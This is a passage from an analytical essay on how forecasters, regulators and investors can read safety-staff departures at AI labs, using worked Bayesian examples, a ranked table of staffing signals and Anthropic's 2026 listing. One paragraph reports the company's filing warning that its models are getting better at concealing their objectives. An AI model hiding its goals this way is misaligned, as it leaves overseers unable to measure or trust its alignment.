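Suppose instead that all three objected to the same decision. After one resigns over it, the other two are more likely to leave, whether the decision was reckless or merely unpopular. The ratio for the second resignation should be how much more likely it is at a poor lab than at a good one, given that the first has happened. If people tend to follow their friends out of both kinds of lab, this ratio is close to 1. An outsider who used 2 for the first resignation and 1.2 for each of the others would get a combined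 ratio of 2.9 and an estimate of 55%.

Researchers often leave in groups. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google together in August 2026 to launch a start-up. Two of the researchers behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, moved to Anthropic shortly after their colleague John Jumper did. The four departures from Google are better understood as one joint decision than as four independent judgments of the company. Likewise, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October was a single decision by the company.

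The later exits can still add evidence. If 15 people resign over a decision instead of two, the objection is more widely shared and less likely to come from a personal quarrel. The extra exits are most informative when the people leaving come from different teams and describe different problems that they each saw firsthand.

The same double counting can happen between exits and other news. An outsider who already lowered their opinion of OpenAI because of the Hugging Face break-in shouldn't lower it again because David Robinson or Joe Benton mentions the break-in. They should update only on what a departing employee adds, such as Robinson's claim that staff were too busy to consider large changes.

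### When an expected exit doesn't happen

If a departure raises an outsider's estimate that a lab has poor safety practice, a year without one must lower it. In the earlier example, 70% of poor labs and 80% of good ones kept their head of safety for the year. The likelihood ratio is 70 to 80, or 0.875, so the estimate falls from 30% to 27%. This is smaller than the rise to 39% after a departure because years without one are common at both kinds of lab. Journalists don't report that a head of safety is still in the job, so someone who relies on the news will raise their estimate after every departure but won't lower it after years without one. After several years, they will be too pessimistic about every lab.

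A lack of departures is more informative when there was a particular reason to expect some. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lock-up ends and safety staff can finally sell their shares. An outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that several of them will leave within three months if the lab's practice is poor, and a 30% chance if it is good. If several leave, the ratio is 2, and the outsider's estimate that practice is poor rises from 30% to 46%. If they stay, the ratio is about 0.57 (40% to 70%), and the estimate falls to 20%.

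This works only if the outsider would have noticed the exits. If news of them had only an even chance of getting out, three months of silence would lower the estimate only to 26%. An outsider relying on career profiles would be sensible to wait until people have had time to update them. Staff may also stay because they have other unvested shares, which would make their staying less reassuring.

An outsider can avoid some of these mistakes by writing down, before the lock-up ends, how many exits they expect and what each outcome would mean. Afterwards, how much they already trust the lab can easily determine whether they call six resignations an exodus or attribute them all to the share price.

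## Which staffing signals should forecasters, regulators and investors use?

Writing down expectations in advance helps only if the outsider is watching a useful signal. The ideal staffing signal would be visible from outside, much more common at careless labs than at careful ones, and hard for a lab to fake. No real signal meets all three criteria well. The table ranks ten signals from most to least useful. Nobody has tested them on AI labs, so the ranking is a judgement based on accident inquiries, studies of other industries and the few cases at the labs themselves. The order of neighbouring rows is especially uncertain.

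| Signal | Can outsiders see it? | How strong is the evidence? | How easily could a lab manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit with a stated safety reason, at personal cost | Yes, if the person speaks publicly | Strong if the person describes failures they saw, otherwise modest | With difficulty, though confidentiality terms can keep details out |
| Dismissal after someone raised concerns | Sometimes | Potentially strong, but people usually dispute the facts | Easily, by giving another reason |
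| Successor's rank and reporting line | Usually | Moderate, mainly from cases such as Texas City | Titles easily, real authority less so |
| Safety team dissolved or merged | Usually, through the press | Moderate, depending on who takes over the work | Easily, by calling it integration |
| Repeated turnover in one safety post | Mostly, for senior posts | Moderate, with small effects in Ohio's nursing homes | Easily, by renaming the post |
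| Long vacancy | Partly | Weak to moderate | Easily, by naming an interim head |
| Changes on the board's safety committee | Often at listed companies, less often elsewhere | Weak, for lack of studies | Hard to hide, but a lab can appoint members who won't object |
| Moves to a rival's safety team | Mostly, through career profiles | Weak, because pay and friends also attract people | With difficulty |
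| Safety staff as a share of headcount | Rarely | Weak | Very easily, by relabelling staff |
| Total turnover | Roughly, and months late | Very weak | Fairly easily, by using contractors |

A resignation over safety should rank first among staffing signals only when the person describes something they saw. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic, but he had not seen the company compromise safety. An account from someone who ran a test and watched managers ignore the result would be much more informative. A dismissal could be just as informative, but outsiders often can't find out what the person did, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

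Repeated turnover has the best statistical support of the ten signals, but it ranks below the successor's reporting line because its effects in Ohio were small and the reporting line directly affects whether anyone can delay a launch. Someone who distrusts case studies could reasonably reverse this order.

A long vacancy should be dangerous if losing knowledge does harm, but vacancies were not a significant warning sign in the 1986 nuclear trial. A lab may also take months to hire because it is choosing carefully.

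Headcount is becoming a worse measure of safety work as AI does more of it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 S-1, the filing required before a company first sells shares to the American public, that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. A lab could therefore do more safety work with the same number of people, while each person who can check the models' work becomes harder to replace.

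### How a lab could manipulate the signals

A lab can make its staffing look better than it is without lying, for example by renaming posts or paying people to stay. Managers also do these things for ordinary reasons, so an outsider who spots one shouldn't assume anyone meant to deceive.

Outsiders can track turnover in safety leadership by asking who approved the safety tests for each model over the past three years. Tracking job titles instead can miss departures when a lab reorganises. Suppose two heads of safety have left a lab in two years and a third is about to go. On the day the third leaves, the lab abolishes the post and divides its duties between a new "vice president of trust" and a new "director of model behaviour". Anyone who tracks only current job titles will then see two posts that nobody has ever left.

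Paying people to stay moves departures to a later year. Suppose six people on a safety team of 40 plan to resign this year. Managers offer four of them shares that vest next January, so only two leave and turnover is 5% instead of 15%. The next year the four collect their shares and go, along with six others who would have left anyway, and turnover jumps to 25%. The average over both years is still 15%, which is a better guide than the reassuring first figure or the alarming second one.

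A lab can also make its safety staff look larger by reclassifying employees. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 (3%) test its models for severe dangers. It then puts them in a "safety and trust" division with 140 product engineers who filter spam and catch payment fraud. Safety staff are now 10% of the company, although nobody's work has changed. If ten of the original 60 leave, turnover in the division is about 5%, while turnover among the people who test for severe dangers is about 17%. An outsider should ask how many people work full time on each hazard.

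The hardest manipulation to detect is when a lab keeps critics in their posts but takes away their authority, because nobody leaves and no title changes. For example, managers might stop inviting the head of safety to launch meetings, then later rewrite the launch rules so that the head "advises" and a product executive approves. The head stays, perhaps because of unvested shares or in the hope of regaining influence, and the lab can point to years of stable leadership.

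Outsiders can ask when the head of safety last delayed a launch, and check whether the lab's published safety framework still requires the head's approval. If the head has never delayed a launch, the lab may always finish its tests in time, but that explanation becomes less believable with each launch.

### What forecasters can do

Forecasters can settle definitions before there is anything to argue about. For example, OpenAI had an interim successor in place soon after Johannes Heidecke's exit became public in July. A question such as "Will the lab replace its head of safety within 60 days?" is useless unless it specifies whether an interim counts. A careful forecaster would:

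1. Define the post by its duties, so that a new title doesn't change the answer.
2. Date each exit by the last day of work and each lapse by when it happened.
3. Name the source that will settle the question, and decide what to do if the source is silent.
4. Record one probability that takes the staffing news into account and another that ignores it.
5. Score every forecast, including those for quarters when nobody left.

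The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a lab will name a successor within 60 days scores 0.09 if the lab does and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Scores like these can show within a year or two whether someone is good at predicting vacancies and further exits, but not whether departures help to predict harm. Suppose a departure should raise the estimated chance of a serious lapse from 13% to 15%. Even if 15% is exactly right, forecasting 15% instead of 13% improves the Brier score by only 0.0004 on average. A forecaster would need about 5,000 such forecasts for the average improvement to be twice its standard error.

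### What regulators can do

A regulator with the right legal powers could overcome most of these manipulations. Payroll records show who worked at a lab and when. With job descriptions as well, a regulator could count people by what they do, include contractors, and apply the same turnover formula to every lab. Pay records would also show whether a year with few departures followed a round of retention bonuses.

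Confidential exit interviews could reveal problems that payroll records don't show. The interviewer should work for the regulator or another outside body and ask everyone who leaves a safety team the same factual questions, such as whether anyone overruled a test result they reported, or whether they raised a concern and what happened next. People who left for better pay should be interviewed too. Otherwise the regulator would hear mostly from people who left in protest and would have no base rate for complaints.

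Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small team. If three people understand a test and one of them leaves, a question from the regulator about that test reveals who talked. Unless the danger is immediate, the regulator could wait until several people have described the same problem. It could also visit all labs on a partly random schedule so that managers can't tell what prompted a visit.

A staffing signal can justify an inspection but not a penalty. In the earlier example, an outsider who heard only that a head of safety had left should put the chance of poor safety practice at 39%. If a regulator fined every such lab, 61% of the fines would fall on labs with good practice. Fines would also give every lab a strong reason to manipulate the signal in the ways described above. An inspection takes up some of a well-run lab's time, and the regulator could then base any penalty on what the inspectors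 find.

A departure may not change a regulator's decision about whether to inspect a lab. If the benefit of catching poor practice is five times the cost of an inspection, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of poor practice is above 20%. The regulator in this example already put that chance at 30% before anyone left, and the departure raises it to 39%. The departure therefore changes the decision only if the threshold is between 30% and 39%. Its main use is to help a regulator with few inspectors choose which lab to inspect first.

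### What investors can do

Investors can question a lab's managers and read its listing documents, though much of the wording in those documents will be standard. In its October filing, Anthropic said it was "highly dependent on the continued service" of its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Anthropic also warned that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business.

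Technology companies routinely give warnings like these, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic depends on a few people more than its rivals do. The sentence about key staff also doesn't single out safety staff, so an investor can't tell from it whether losing the people who test models would worry the company as much as losing those who train them.

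The same trade publication cites Anthropic's own research, published that month, which found that the junior share of employees in the company's technical departments fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, as AI agents took on more hours of work. If safety teams have changed in the same way, fewer people may be learning to do the jobs of those who leave next.

Investors can learn more from how the company allocates power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of shares. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, choose a majority of the board. The other is a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company they own.

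In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and then the Trust will. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A co-founder's exit could therefore matter to investors even if that person does no safety work, because it brings a change of control closer.

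For a particular launch, the posts to watch are those with the power to stop it, which Rohan Sharma (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. (He advises on AI standards and is not the Mrinank Sharma who led safeguards research at Anthropic.) Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments, and the plans based on them, are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' AI. A new Responsible Scaling Officer should therefore interest investors more than the departure of a better-known researcher. It is less clear what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and Sharma advises investors to ask how the company would resolve disputes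 among management, the board and the Trust.

He recommends that they test any lab in three ways:

- **Authority:** Who can pause a launch, what evidence triggers a pause, and who can override it? The person who overrides it should record the reasons before the release.
- **Money:** What would a 90-day delay do to cash, customer contracts and staff pay?
- **Consequences:** What happens to managers who bypass the rules?

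Anthropic could probably pass a simple version of the money test. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Its older models would also keep bringing in revenue if it delayed a new one. But the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so managers could still feel strong pressure to launch on time. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

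Investors have limited power to act on the answers. Sharma notes that an outside investor or group can enforce the Trust agreement in court only if it has held at least 10% of a defined set of votes for at least a year. In October New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of its work. The company listed the next month and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A small shareholder's most realistic options are to ask questions, join with larger shareholders, or sell.

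Exits prompted by the listing could begin before the lock-up ends, because staff could sell 10% of their shares on 19 November (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Immigration policy could also cause exits unrelated to safety. Anthropic warned that it might make skilled staff harder to keep (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The company also feared "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" because of its positions on AI policy (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). US authorities approved 219 people for skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. If a few safety researchers left because they lost their visas, readers of a turnover rate could not tell those exits from resignations in protest.

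### The first 90 days after a departure

Suppose a publicly traded lab announces that its head of safety is leaving after two years "to pursue new opportunities". It thanks the person warmly and names no successor. The table shows what forecasters, regulators and investors could each do.

| | Forecaster | Regulator | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Make a small change to the estimate, and write questions about the successor, further exits and lapses | Ask the lab who can now delay a launch and who has taken over unfinished work | Ask the same questions, and check for recent share sales or a reorganisation |
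| By day 30 | Ignore repeated coverage of the same exit | Offer confidential interviews to the leaver and some colleagues, and request payroll records | Read the lab's safety framework for duties that belonged to the vacant post |
| By day 60 | Score the question about the successor | Decide whether to inspect | Ask who approved any model released since the exit |
| By day 90 | Score the question about further exits, and leave the one about lapses open for a year | Finish any inspection, and penalise only a breach that it uncovers | Raise unanswered questions with the board or other shareholders, and consider holding fewer shares |

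Sixty days is a reasonable first deadline because it was the top of the usual range for airlines in the FAA's old guidance. A lab may need longer to hire an outsider for a job that few people can do. Having someone with authority do the work in the meantime matters more than meeting the deadline.

Events after a departure is announced should usually change an outsider's estimate more than the announcement did. Suppose the estimated probability of poor safety practice rose from 30% to 39% on the news. On day 40, the lab appoints a respected successor who reports to the chief executive and can delay launches. If that is 0.6 times as likely at a lab with poor practice as at one with good practice, the estimate falls to 28%, slightly below the original 30%. Suppose instead that the lab releases a major model on day 70 and can't say who approved its safety tests. If that is three times as likely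 at a lab with poor practice, the estimate rises from 39% to 66%. Both ratios are invented, but they show why it makes sense to wait for the handover before taking drastic action.

### The cost of false alarms

Outsiders who overreact to departures can make labs less safe. If every resignation from a safety team lowers the share price or brings bad headlines, managers have a reason to hire fewer people who seem likely to resign. They may also keep unhappy staff on the payroll with nothing to do, or insist on stricter confidentiality terms.

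The people who leave can also suffer. A researcher with a sick parent may delay leaving to spare colleagues the publicity, or may leave and find that strangers read it as a coded warning. Someone with a limited complaint, such as one rushed test, may keep quiet for fear that the press will present it as proof that the whole lab is reckless. Colleagues whose savings are in the lab's shares may resent anyone who speaks up. If outsiders punish labs for honest resignation letters, outsiders will see fewer of these letters, which are the most informative signal in the ranking.

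Ignoring departures would also be a mistake, because a handover is a good time to find out who can stop a launch. The more harm a response would do if nothing were wrong, the more evidence it should require. Wrongly moving a forecast by two percentage points does almost no harm, and a lab needs only an afternoon to answer a letter asking who now approves launches. A fine or a public accusation can do lasting damage, so it should wait for evidence of a failure.
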